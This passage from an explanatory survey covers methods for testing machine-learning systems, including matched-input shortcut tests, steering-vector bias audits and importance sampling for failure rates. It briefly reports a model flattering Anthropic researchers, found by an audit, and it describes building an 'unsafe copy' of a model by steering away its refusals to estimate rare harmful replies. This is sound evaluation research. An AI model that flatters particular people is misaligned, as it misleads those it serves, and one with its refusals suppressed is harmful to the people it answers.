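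The method applies adaptive random testing to a pool of existing inputs, with several ways of measuring distance. One uses file compression. Two texts are close if compressing them together produces a file barely larger than compressing one alone, which happens when they share many phrases. The method can also ignore failed tests when it calculates distances, so it avoids inputs similar to those that passed but may choose inputs similar to those that failed. Several similar failures can help a developer see what is wrong with a prompt.

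Ordering tests by compression distance scored about 7 points higher on average than random order, on the scale Weiss and Tonella used, but the results varied greatly between tasks. On a navigation task it scored 82.6, compared with 48.3 for random order. On a logic task with three objects it scored only 35.6, compared with 49.9. The method assumes that texts that look different will also test different behaviour, but two puzzles in the logic task could share nearly every word and still need different reasoning.

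### Internal measures that track the decision

Activations contain much information that does not affect the answer, such as the unused fields that the logit lens detected in Zhong and colleagues' experiments. A measure of internal activity can therefore help choose tests only if it tracks what drives the decision.

*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) studied attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words. It identified heads that take part in a particular task and found that prompts with correct answers activated more of them, and activated them more strongly, than prompts with wrong answers. An evaluator could therefore start with prompts that barely activate these heads. The correlation doesn't show how many failures this would find, and the evaluator must first identify the right heads for each task.

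*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) looks for system prompts, the standing instructions given to a chatbot, that bring back a behaviour the model learned in fine-tuning. It records the activations at the last token before the reply and uses their similarity to predict how often each prompt will bring the behaviour back. It measures the activations and the behaviour on separate sets of questions, so the prediction can't succeed merely because the questions are the same. An evaluator with thousands of candidate prompts could use this score to choose which to test fully, without generating and judging replies to all of them.

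Another approach measures coverage over learned features instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents the activations of the first as a combination of a few features, many of which match a recognizable topic or pattern. *Less is Enough* (2026) defines coverage as the share of task-relevant features that a set of texts activates. If ten features matter for insurance claims and the tests activate eight, coverage is 80%. The paper uses this measure to generate varied data, so it doesn't show that testing the missing features would reveal failures.

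Feature coverage also has problems. In *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025), thousands of prompts activated over 99% of the features in the first layer of some models, but a smaller share in deeper layers. An inactive feature may represent a rare situation that deserves a test, or it may never activate on any input. Retraining the autoencoder can also change the list of features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that even an autoencoder that works well may not learn reproducible features. Covering 80% of one list therefore may not mean the same as covering 80% of another.

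*BehaviorBox* (2025) trains its autoencoder on descriptions of words in context together with the probabilities that two language models give those words, so the features it learns are tied to the models' results. It then looks for features that mark narrow groups of text on which one model does better than the other. An evaluator could use these groups as cells when a developer replaces one model with another.

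A small trial can show whether any of these measures is worth using. The evaluator takes a few hundred inputs with known answers, orders them by the measure and checks whether the failures come earlier than in a random order. Such a trial would have revealed the reversed relationship on film reviews. It should also test ordering by the highest output probability, because a more complicated measure that does no better isn't worth the extra access it requires.

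### Borderline errors and confident ones

Uncertainty scores also work for some language models. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) tested 17 fine-tuned models on three tasks involving code, such as detecting security flaws. Uncertainty scores were effective at finding failures early, while measures based on activations estimated a model's overall accuracy more reliably. Results varied considerably between tasks and models.

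These models chose from fixed labels. Asgari and colleagues excluded models that write free text because the scores can't be applied to them directly. Suppose a chatbot gives a probability of 0.5 to "Your policy covers this" and 0.5 to "Yes, you are covered". DeepGini would be 0.5, although both replies express the same decision. The evaluator has to add up the probabilities of replies that mean the same thing before calculating the score.

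Many developers don't share output probabilities. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) found that a smaller model could choose useful tests for a larger one, even without the larger model's predictions. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) also chooses tests without activations or output scores. Both papers aim to estimate performance from fewer tests, which requires weighting the results to allow for how the tests were chosen.

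Ranking tests by uncertainty finds borderline errors, but its main drawback is that it passes over confident ones. Suppose a loan network has learned the faulty phone rule and approves the affected applications with probability 0.99. Their DeepGini score is about 0.02, so they come near the end of the list. An ordinary applicant close to the debt cutoff, whom the network approves with probability 0.55, scores 0.495 and comes near the beginning. Weiss and Tonella note that the highest probability a network assigns usually makes a failure look less likely than it is.

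Choosing tests at random can catch errors that a network makes confidently, but it can also find far fewer errors overall than choosing the cases the network is unsure about. Suppose an insurer's network has sorted 10,000 claims. It is unsure about 1,000 of them and gets 300 of those wrong. It is confident about the other 9,000 and gets 90 wrong. An evaluator who can check 1,000 claims will find 300 errors by choosing the uncertain ones, compared with 39 on average by choosing at random. But checking only the uncertain claims will miss all 90 confident errors, which may all come from one shortcut that a developer could fix.

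The evaluator could instead check 800 of the uncertain claims and 200 random claims from the rest. If errors are spread evenly within each group, this finds about 240 borderline errors and two confident ones, with an 87% chance of finding at least one confident error. The evaluator gives up about 60 borderline errors to find the two confident ones. This makes sense if the evaluator already knows that the network makes many errors near its cutoffs and wants to learn whether it also relies on something it shouldn't.

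## Testing a suspected shortcut with matched inputs

Confident errors in a learned system often come from a shortcut, and a few errors may suggest which cue the system relies on. Nobody can read the rule from the weights, but an evaluator can test the suspicion with matched inputs, which are identical except for that cue. If the system decides differently on them, the cue affects its decision.

The idea comes from animal psychology. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) retells the story of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but was responding to subtle expressions on the questioner's face. He couldn't answer when he couldn't see the face, so hiding it showed which explanation was right, as a cliff would for the car that detects a rise in the ground. Researchers now use the name "Clever Hans" for machine-learning models that rely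 on shortcuts.

### Building the pairs

Suppose the bank has trained a neural network on its old lending records. Phone applicants in those records were more likely to get a loan, because call-centre staff used to talk weak applicants out of applying. The staff no longer do this. The evaluator suspects that the network still counts a phone application in the applicant's favour, and tests this as follows:

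1. State the hypothesis so that it could turn out to be wrong. Here, it is that changing the channel from branch to phone turns narrow declines into approvals.
2. Take 200 branch applications that the network narrowly declined. Copy each one, changing the channel to phone and nothing else.
3. Choose a control, which is a similar change that should have no effect. Here, the evaluator makes another copy of each application with the channel changed to post.
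4. Write down the predicted decision for every version before running any of them: "decline" for branch, "approve" for phone and "decline" for post.
5. Run all the versions and count the decisions that change.

The evaluator needs the control because almost any change might turn a narrow decline into an approval. If switching to post changes as many decisions as switching to phone, the network does not favor phone applications in particular. A language model that samples its replies may also give different decisions on the same input, so the evaluator should run the unchanged input several times.

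The evaluator can also build pairs that share the cue but have different right answers. For example, the evaluator could take two phone applications that differ only in debt, one in band 3 and the other in band 9. A network that relied entirely on the channel would approve both.

### How many pairs are enough

Suppose 24 of the 200 decisions change with phone and 6 change with post, including 4 that change with both. Those 4 can't show any difference between the two channels, which leaves 20 that change only with phone and 2 that change only with post.

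If phone had no more effect than post, each of these 22 applications would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The chance of 20 or more falling on the phone side would be

(231 + 22 + 1) / 2^22, or about 1 in 16,500,

where 231, 22 and 1 are the numbers of ways to get 20, 21 and 22 heads in 22 tosses. The evaluator can therefore be confident that the phone channel has an effect of its own. But the written predictions also show that the effect is weak, since 176 of the 200 predicted approvals didn't happen.

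Smaller effects need more pairs to detect. If no decision changes with the control, the evaluator needs at least five that change with the cue. This is because the probability of a fair coin landing heads five times in a row is 1 in 32, or about 3%, while the probability of four in a row is about 6%. The table shows how many applications give a 90% chance of seeing at least five changes.

| Share of decisions that the cue changes | Applications needed |
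|---|---|
| 20% | 38 |
| 10% | 78 |
| 5% | 158 |
| 1% | 798 |

Noise quickly increases the number of applications the evaluator needs. If 10% of decisions change only with the cue and 3% change only with the control, the evaluator needs about 240 instead of 78.

If the system always gives the same answer to the same input, one changed decision proves that the channel can affect the outcome. The larger sample shows whether the effect is specific to phone applications and how common it is among narrow declines. An evaluator who tests 20 cues that have no effect at the 5% significance level should expect about one to appear to have an effect by chance, so any apparent effect needs to be tested again on new applications.

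### A copyright tag on horse pictures

The hardest part is often thinking of the right cue to test. Asking a language model to explain its decision may suggest one, but the explanation can be false. Researchers found several well-known shortcuts in other ways.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. On horses, a neural network scored 81.6 out of 100 and a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model, scored 80.5, so the scores gave no sign that the two worked differently.

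The researchers got the hypothesis from heatmaps, which they made by dividing each classifier's output score among the pixels of the picture and colouring each pixel by its share. The neural network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted a copyright tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed in almost a decade.

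When the researchers removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognized the horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it a horse. The second test helps because removing a tag might also damage something else in the picture that the classifier needs. These individual examples show that the tag can decide the label, but not how often it does.

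Checking heatmaps by hand is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also grouped similar ones automatically. This revealed a shortcut in the neural network that they had missed. To make the pictures square, they had filled in the borders, and the network had learned to recognize aeroplanes partly by the plain blue filling. Changing the filling strongly affected its output. A system that passes a matched test for one cue may still rely on another.

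### Markers on chest X-rays

In the copyright case, a minority of the horse pictures contained the cue. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, studied a worse arrangement that several published COVID-19 detectors had used. The 408 X-rays of infected patients came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 others came from one American hospital, so any difference between the sources matched the diagnosis perfectly.

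The researchers trained networks on these images, but the networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spanish hospitals. Simpler models did no better, and the gap did not close when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. These results made shortcuts the most likely explanation but did not show which shortcuts the networks used.

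Heatmaps then highlighted the markers that distinguish the left and right sides of the body, and these markers differed in style between the sources. The researchers also trained a separate network to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa, and it often added or removed the markers.

To test the suspicion, they swapped the markers between one positive and one negative X-ray. As a control, they made 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size. The marker swap lowered the log-odds of COVID-19 by 5.63 for the positive image and raised them by 13.85 for the negative image. Assuming natural logs, as is usual, the odds fell by a factor of about 280 and rose by a factor of about a million. The reported p-values imply that none of the random swaps had as large an effect on the positive image, and only four did on the negative one.

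The random patches rule out the explanation that the network was reacting to any pasted rectangle. But the figures come from a single pair of images, so they don't give the average effect of a marker.

DeGrave and colleagues also found that testing at a new hospital can miss a shortcut. Infected and uninfected patients were positioned differently in both the American-based and the Spanish data, so a network could use positioning successfully in both. A matched test can expose such a cue because it deliberately breaks the link between the cue and infection. When the researchers moved the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top of the image, where they usually appeared in positive ones, the log-odds rose by 6.57.

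### Sentences that share the same words

An evaluator can sometimes predict a shortcut just by counting training examples. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) examined models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor" but not from "The actor was paid by the judge", although those two sentences contain the same words.

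They suspected that models might ignore this difference and accept any second sentence built from the words of the first. This shortcut gave the right answer in 2,158 training examples and the wrong answer in only 261. They suspected two narrower versions of the shortcut as well, and wrote templates to generate HANS, a test set of 30,000 sentence pairs. The shortcuts would give the wrong answer for half of these pairs. The table shows the results for BERT, one of the strongest models of the time.

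| A model using the shortcut accepts a sentence if it is... | Training examples for and against | BERT's score where the shortcut is right | BERT's score where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| made of words from the original | 2,158 and 261 | 95% | 16% |
| an unbroken run of words from the original | 1,274 and 72 | 99% | 4% |
| a complete grammatical unit of the original | 1,004 and 58 | 98% | 16% |

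BERT had scored 84% on the ordinary test set. Guessing would have scored 50% on HANS, so BERT's low scores there are strong evidence that it was using something like the suspected shortcuts.

Another possible explanation is that the sentences in the last column are harder. McCoy and colleagues checked this with people recruited online, who scored 75% where the shortcuts gave the right answer and 77% where they gave the wrong one. The people found HANS difficult, but their mistakes didn't follow BERT's pattern.

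The detailed results also show that the hypothesis was too simple, because BERT did not ignore word order completely. It scored 0% when the subject and object were swapped, but 39% on sentences such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist", from which it doesn't follow that the actor saw the doctor.

Adding 30,000 examples similar to those in HANS to the training data raised BERT's scores on HANS to about 100% without lowering its score on the ordinary test. But this didn't always teach it the general rule. In one experiment, the right answer for every passive sentence in the extra examples was "doesn't follow". BERT then got every passive example wrong when the right answer was "follows", probably because it had learned to reject passives. An evaluator should therefore withhold some patterns from the developer, so that retraining on the published tests can't hide the problem.

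### Written labels on objects

White-box access can suggest cues an evaluator might never think of. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied CLIP, an OpenAI model that connects images with text. They looked for the images that activated each neuron most strongly and found neurons that responded to an idea in several forms. One responded to spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man.

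Another neuron responded to piggy banks and to the text "$$$". If this neuron helped CLIP recognize piggy banks, adding dollar signs to a picture of something else should make CLIP label it a piggy bank. OpenAI reported that this worked with a picture of a dog, and that handwritten labels could often make the model misclassify photographs too.

The idea came only partly from the neurons. According to the contributor notes by Goh and colleagues, Alec Radford first noticed that CLIP was learning to read. After the team discovered that CLIP used text to classify images, he proposed attacks with written text. From the neurons, the team could see why such attacks might work and which words to try.

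Failing to find a neuron for a cue is weak evidence that a model ignores it. CLIP could often recognize photographs taken in San Francisco, but researchers studying it never found a San Francisco neuron. They believed the information was spread across many neurons.

### Stated gender and steered gender in language models

A prompt to a current language model can convey the same information in many ways, so it is harder to change only one cue. Some matched tests are still simple, as in the AuditBench experiments of 2026, where the investigator exposed a model's flattery of Anthropic researchers by comparing its replies to researchers from different companies. But an evaluator who suspects gender bias could change the stated gender, pronouns, first name or hobbies, and these tests may give different results.

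Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, changed the model's internal representation of gender instead. They gave language models descriptions of 1,000 loan applicants, based on a German credit dataset, and measured the probability that each model would classify the applicant as a bad risk. For the ordinary input test, they ran each description with the gender stated as female and then as male.

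For the internal test, they first found a steering vector, which is a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a concept. To find it, they ran the model on sentences containing gender stereotypes and recorded its activations. They averaged the activations, giving more weight to sentences that the model associated more strongly with one gender, and measured everything relative to neutral sentences.

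They then tested each loan application in these steps:

1. Set the applicant's stated gender to "unknown" and run the model up to the chosen layer.
2. Measure how far the activations lie along the gender direction, and remove that part.
3. Add the steering vector multiplied by a number λ, from −1 for masculine to 1 for feminine, in steps of 0.2.
4. Let the remaining layers finish the calculation, and record the probability of "bad risk".
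5. Fit a straight line to the probabilities at different values of λ. The slope measures how sensitive the decision is to gender.

In symbols, the altered activations are

h′ = h − ρv̂ + λv,

where h is the original set of activations, v is the steering vector, v̂ is the same direction with length 1, and ρ is the amount of gender signal already present. Suppose a layer has only two activations, (3, 4) relative to neutral text, and gender lies entirely along the first. Removing the gender signal gives (0, 4). If v is (2, 0) and λ is 0.5, the model continues from (1, 4).

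If the average probability of "bad risk" is 42% at λ = −1, 40% at 0 and 38% at 1, the slope is −2 percentage points. The auditor decides beforehand how large a slope is acceptable. For qualities that should affect the decision, such as an applicant's grades in college admissions, the auditor can instead require a minimum slope.

### What steering found in credit scoring

The table shows the results in percentage points. A negative number means the model was less likely to rate women than men as bad risks.

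| Model | Stated gender | Steering | Strongly gendered first names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.69 | −5.11 | −4.26 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.16 | −2.36 | −2.94 |
| Fin-Llama3, trained further on financial text | +1.10 | −3.66 | −1.84 |

An auditor who changed only the stated gender would have found almost no bias in Llama-3.1 and would have got the direction of the bias wrong for Fin-Llama3. However, the steering figures aren't on quite the same scale, because they give the change for one unit of λ, and going from the masculine end to the feminine end takes two units.

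The last column shows the most important check. Cyberey and colleagues replaced the stated gender with first names from American birth records. With names given almost entirely to one sex, the gap for Llama-3.1 was 4.26 points, much closer to the steering result. The gap shrank as they included less strongly gendered names, eventually to 0.54 points. The bias therefore appears with ordinary inputs, though a first name may also suggest age, class or ethnicity.

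They made two further checks on credit scoring. A steering vector from a different set of texts gave −4.82 for Llama-3.1, close to the original −5.11, but only −0.93 for Ministral, compared with the original −2.36. They also measured how much of the variation in decisions each of the other variables, such as credit history, explained. Steering changed these shares by at most 0.01, while adding names changed them by up to 0.07. This suggests that steering affected gender without disturbing much else that the decision depended on.

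Steering didn't always find a larger effect than the input tests did. For a fourth model, Qwen2.5-7B, the paper gives two different figures for the effect of stated gender, but both are larger than the steering result of −1.17. In a college admissions task, stating an applicant's race changed Qwen's acceptance rate by 3.18 points, while steering gave a slope of 0.88.

The evidence is much less clear in a task about criminal trials. The models convicted or acquitted a defendant based only on a sentence the defendant had said, written in African American or mainstream American English. Saul-7B, a model trained on legal text, convicted speakers of African American English 2.9 points more often. Steering towards the model's representation of black speakers gave a slope of 19.7 points, but a vector from other texts, applied at a different layer, gave a slope of 4.6 points. When the prompt stated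 the defendant's race, Saul-7B convicted black defendants 14.7 points less often.

All four models in that task convicted fewer defendants described as black. Cyberey and colleagues suggest that the tests disagree partly because models often associate a sentence with a different racial group from the one in the dataset's labels. They didn't run the name test on this task, so the large slope for Saul-7B has much less support than the credit result for Llama-3.1.

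### Internal states that no real input produces

Steering may create internal states that no real input would produce. A layer with thousands of activations can hold far more combinations of values than actual loan applications produce. If steering pushes the model outside that range, the later layers may respond strangely, and the slope will measure a reaction that no customer could trigger.

Edited inputs can have a similar problem, since a photo agency is unlikely to put its horse tag on a picture of a sports car. But someone could submit that picture, while nobody outside the developer can submit a set of activations.

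Cyberey and colleagues reduce the risk by matching the size of the steering vector to the range of gender signal in their example sentences, leaving out the most extreme tenth at each end. This keeps the change within a range that the model produces for some text. However, those sentences described people, and a loan application may never carry as strong a signal. Even if it does, that signal may not occur together with the application's other activations. The method also assumes that a concept lies along one straight line, which isn't true of every concept in a language model.

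An evaluator can check how much this matters by measuring the gender signal in real applications before removing it. If the signal runs only from −0.1 to 0.1 on the scale of λ, a slope of −5.11 would produce a difference of about one percentage point between the extremes, rather than ten. The evaluator can also use distance-based surprise to check whether the steered activations lie unusually far from those of real applications.

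The strongest reply to the objection is an ordinary input that has the same effect as steering, as first names did for Llama-3.1. The evaluator can use steering to decide which concepts to test thoroughly for such inputs, and report a failure only when the search finds one. For Saul-7B, the nearest equivalent is the difference between dialects, which is in the same direction but only 2.9 points.

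## Estimating failure rates from targeted tests

Targeted tests make a system look worse than it is because the evaluator chose inputs the system seemed likely to fail on. The evaluator can correct for this if they drew the tests at random with known probabilities.

Suppose an insurer's network sorts claims, and 1% of the claims are handwritten. The evaluator suspects that the network reads handwriting badly. In fact it gets 10% of handwritten claims wrong and 0.01% of typed ones, so its true failure rate in use is

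0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 0.01% = 0.11%.

The evaluator, who doesn't know these figures, draws 500 claims at random from each group. About 50 of the handwritten claims fail, and probably none of the typed ones do. The failure rate across all the tests is therefore about 5%, roughly 45 times the true rate.

### Weighting each group by its share of use

Let W_i be the share of real inputs that belong to group i, n_i the number of tests in that group and f_i the number that fail. Every input belongs to exactly one group, so the overall failure rate is the sum of the groups' rates, each multiplied by W_i. Replacing each unknown rate with the observed one gives the stratified estimate:

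estimate = Σ W_i · f_i / n_i.

With 50 handwritten failures and no typed ones, this is 0.01 × 50/500 + 0.99 × 0/500, or 0.10%.

The estimate is right on average only if the tests within each group are a random sample of that group's real inputs. Many tests from earlier sections, such as applications placed on either side of a cutoff, matched pairs and fuzzer inputs, don't meet this condition. They are good for finding faults, but the evaluator has to leave them out of the calculation because nobody knows how many real inputs each represents.

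The shares have to come from records of real use. If they change later, the evaluator can update the estimate without running new tests, provided the failure rate within each group stays the same. If handwritten claims rise to 5% of the total, for example, the failure rate rises to 0.51%.

### How to divide the tests

The standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true value. For the stratified estimate it is

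√( Σ W_i² · θ_i(1 − θ_i) / n_i ),

where θ_i is the true failure rate in group i. The table compares three ways of using 1,000 tests on the insurer's network.

| How the evaluator chooses the tests | Handwritten | Typed | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all claims | About 10 | About 990 | 0.105 |
| Half from each group | 500 | 500 | 0.046 |
| The best possible split | 233 | 767 | 0.041 |

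Random testing would need about 6,600 tests to match the best split.

To find that split, consider what one extra test is worth. Adding a test to group i reduces the square of the standard error by about W_i² · θ_i(1 − θ_i) / n_i². If this were larger for one group than for another, moving a test there would improve the estimate. At the best split it is therefore equal for all groups, which means that

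n_i is proportional to W_i · √(θ_i(1 − θ_i)).

Statisticians call this Neyman allocation. It gives 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003 for handwritten claims and 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for typed ones, so about 77% of the tests go to the group the evaluator thought was safe.

Although 91% of the failures are in handwritten claims, more tests help with typed claims, where most of the uncertainty lies. The evaluator multiplies the handwritten failure rate by 0.01, so an error in that rate hardly changes the estimate. With 500 tests in each group, one more handwritten failure raises the estimate by 0.002 percentage points. A single typed failure raises it by almost 0.2 points, which is more than the entire true rate.

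The standard error also makes the result look more certain than it is. There is a 93% chance that none of the 767 typed tests fails, in which case the estimate will be close to 0.10%. But by the rule of three, 767 tests with no failures show only that the failure rate for typed claims is below about 0.39%, so the true overall rate could still be nearly 0.5%. An evaluator who ran 1,000 random tests and saw one failure could claim about the same limit. Targeting therefore improves the estimate a lot but barely lowers the upper limit an evaluator can claim. Showing that typed claims fail no more than 0.01% of the time would take about 30,000 typed tests with no failures.

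The best split also depends on the failure rates being measured. A common solution is to estimate them with a small pilot, but if 100 typed claims all pass, their observed failure rate is zero and the formula allocates them no more tests. A safer method is to add one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to each group before using the formula. The estimated failure rate for typed claims is then 1/102, and if ten of 100 handwritten claims failed in the pilot, typed claims get 97% of the next tests. The evaluator can recalculate the split as results come in.

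### Splitting tests to find faults

An evaluator who wants to find and repair faults should divide the tests differently. Bertolino, Miranda and colleagues, in *Adaptive Test Case Allocation, Selection and Generation*, describe a method called covrel+ that combines the operational distribution with code coverage. To choose from an existing set of tests, it works in rounds:

1. Divide the tests among groups of inputs according to how often each group occurs in use.
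2. Within each group, favour tests that run code which earlier tests have rarely reached.
3. Run the tests and repair any faults they reveal.
4. Multiply each group's observed failure rate by its share of use, and shift the next round's tests towards the groups with the highest results.

If the insurer's network were not repaired, step 4 would move towards giving 91% of the tests to handwritten claims. The best split for estimation would give them 23%, and each split is sensible for its purpose.

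Bertolino and colleagues tried covrel+ on 16 versions of four common Unix programs with planted faults. It needed 160 tests on average to find every fault that the existing tests could detect, while choosing tests by the operational distribution alone took 226. The covrel+ method did better on 13 of the 16 versions. Choosing by the operational distribution alone did better when the faults were concentrated in a few groups that users also reached often, because covrel+ used tests to check the other groups.

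To estimate the finished program's failure rate, the evaluator needs a new random sample from the repaired version. The targeted tests don't give this rate because the program changes with every repair and, under this method, the evaluator favors some tests within a group over others.

### Weighting individual inputs

The evaluator can also give every input its own probability of becoming a test. Let p(x) be the probability of input x in real use (the Q of the first section) and q(x) the probability that the evaluator draws it as a test. With σ(x) again equal to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the failure rate is

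θ = Σ p(x) · σ(x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · σ(x).

The second form multiplies and divides by q(x), which doesn't change the value as long as q(x) isn't zero. This form shows how to estimate θ from tests drawn with probabilities q(x) instead of p(x). The evaluator counts each failure as p(x)/q(x) failures instead of one, then divides the total by the number of tests. This is called importance sampling.

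Suppose the insurer's evaluator tosses a coin before each test to choose between a handwritten and a typed claim. Handwritten claims are then 50 times as common as in real use, so each handwritten failure has a weight of 1/50, or 0.02, and each typed failure has a weight of 0.99/0.5, or 1.98. In 1,000 tests the evaluator expects 50 handwritten failures and 0.05 typed ones. The weighted total is 50 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 1.98 = 1.099, and dividing by 1,000 gives the true rate of 0.11%.

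The best q(x) would draw only failing inputs, in proportion to how often they occur. Every test would then have a weight of θ, so one test would be enough. Nobody can do this without already knowing θ and where the failures are, but the closer an evaluator gets to it, the fewer tests the estimate needs.

### Regions with no tests

Weighting can't correct for a region that has no tests. If q(x) is zero for some inputs that occur in use, their failures never enter the sum. An evaluator who tested only handwritten claims would learn that they contribute about 0.1 percentage points to the failure rate, but the typed claims could still contribute anything from zero to 99 points.

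A region with very few tests is nearly as bad and harder to notice. Suppose some kind of claim makes up 1% of real use, but each test has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of drawing one. Each failure on such a claim has a weight of 100, but 90% of 1,000-test runs will include none of these claims. The estimate will then be too low if those claims fail, and nothing in the results will look unusual.

The usual protection against very large weights is to draw a fixed share of the tests from ordinary use. If one test in ten comes from the ordinary-use distribution p(x) and the rest from the targeted distribution, then q(x) is at least p(x)/10 everywhere, so no weight p(x)/q(x) can be larger than ten.

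### Active testing

Often the evaluator already has a pool of real inputs and the main cost is finding out the right answers. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, proposed a way to choose which ones to check:

1. Fit a surrogate that predicts the right answer for each input in the pool.
2. Use it to estimate the probability that the tested model is wrong on each input.
3. Draw one input at random, with inputs that are more likely to be wrong having a higher chance.
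4. Get the right answer from the oracle, refit the surrogate and repeat.

The surrogate should differ from the model under test, so that it has a chance of disagreeing with the model's confident errors.

Because each input leaves the pool after its test, the simple weight p(x)/q(x) isn't quite right. If the evaluator tests M inputs from a pool of N, and the m-th one had probability q_m of being drawn from those remaining, its weight is

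v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · [1/((N − m + 1) · q_m) − 1].

If every remaining input was equally likely to be picked, q_m is 1/(N − m + 1), so the square bracket is zero and the weight is 1. With a single test, the formula reduces to 1/(N · q_1), the ordinary importance weight. As M approaches N, the weights approach 1, because the evaluator is then close to counting every failure in the pool.

The estimate applies to the pool, so the pool has to be a random sample from real use. For large language models, refitting a surrogate after each answer takes a lot of computation, but Berrada and colleagues found that their small surrogate worked without refitting.

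### Rare failures in simulators

A pool of real inputs is no help if failures are so rare that the pool probably contains none. Researchers working on simulated robots and cars had this problem before language models made it common.

Learning systems fail more often early in training, so in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a predictor on the failures of earlier, weaker versions of an agent and used it to choose starting conditions for testing the final version. On a simulated humanoid and a driving task, the method found failures and estimated their rate in minutes to hours instead of days. The predictor is less useful if the final agent fails in situations that the earlier versions handled well.

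In the same year, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues applied importance sampling to a self-driving system in simulated highway traffic, in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*. They ran a batch of simulations, picked out the most dangerous ones, made similar traffic more likely in the next batch and repeated this several times. This method was 2 to 20 times as fast as random simulation. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained the surrounding cars to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments and reported tests 1,000 to 100,000 times as fast. These speedups aren't directly comparable, because random testing takes longer when failures are rarer, which makes any targeted method look faster by comparison. The estimated failure rates depend on how well the simulated traffic matches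 real roads.

Multilevel splitting, another method from this field, breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. Suppose one drive in ten comes within five metres of another car, one in ten of those comes within two metres, and one in ten of those ends in a crash. The crash rate is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. The evaluator can estimate each factor with a small number of simulations by restarting from the drives that reached the previous stage. Webb and colleagues applied multilevel splitting to image classifiers in 2019.

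### Rare replies to a single prompt

A language model that samples its replies can give a harmful answer to a prompt that it nearly always refuses. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely reply, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. For 74% of the requests, at least one of 10,000 random replies was harmful. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

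Sampling 10,000 replies to every prompt is too expensive for routine use, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling:

1. Make an unsafe copy of the model by adding a steering vector that discourages refusals.
2. Generate replies from the unsafe copy, and let an automatic judge mark the harmful ones.
3. Weight each harmful reply by the probability that the original model would give it, divided by the probability that the unsafe copy would.
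4. Add up the weights and divide by the number of replies.

If 400 of 1,000 replies from the unsafe copy are harmful and those 400 have an average weight of 0.00025, the original model's estimated probability of a harmful reply is 400 × 0.00025 / 1,000, or 1 in 10,000.

The unsafe copy must be able to produce every reply that the original can. Angell and colleagues ensured this by mixing the two models' probabilities at every token, or by switching to the original after the first few tokens. Mixing at every token gives weaker protection than mixing whole tests. If the original has a 10% share at each token, the weight of a 50-token reply could in principle reach 10^50. The unsafe copy may therefore miss a kind of harmful reply that the original tends to produce. To reduce this risk, the researchers tried many settings on a tenth of the prompts and kept the one that best matched the original's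 harmful replies.

The estimates agreed with those from ordinary sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary replies would contain no harmful reply 95% of the time. The comparison is least reliable for the rarest cases, because even 10,000 ordinary replies would contain only about one harmful reply. The method needs white-box access to steer the model and calculate the weights.

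### Outputs too rare to sample

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center asked how often random text of a certain type, such as strings of Spanish words, would make a language model predict a particular next token. The model they studied always gives its most likely output, so only the input is random.

They used three very small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight types of text. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2^32 inputs, or about 4.3 billion, for each type. They then picked up to 256 tokens per type with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method was limited to roughly 65,536 runs of the model, too few for random sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

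Two of the methods use importance sampling. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) changes how often each token appears in the input:

1. Draw a batch of inputs, starting with ordinary random ones.
2. Use gradients to measure how much each possible token, at each position, would raise the model's score for the target.
3. Make the tokens that raise it more common, and draw the next batch.
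4. Weight every input that produces the target by p(x)/q(x), and average over all the batches.

It treats each position separately, so it can miss an output that appears only when, for example, the last two tokens are the same. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) avoids this by repeatedly changing one input. At each step, it picks a random position, uses the gradient to propose a new token there, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that favors inputs with a high score for the target. It discards the early steps and weights the rest.

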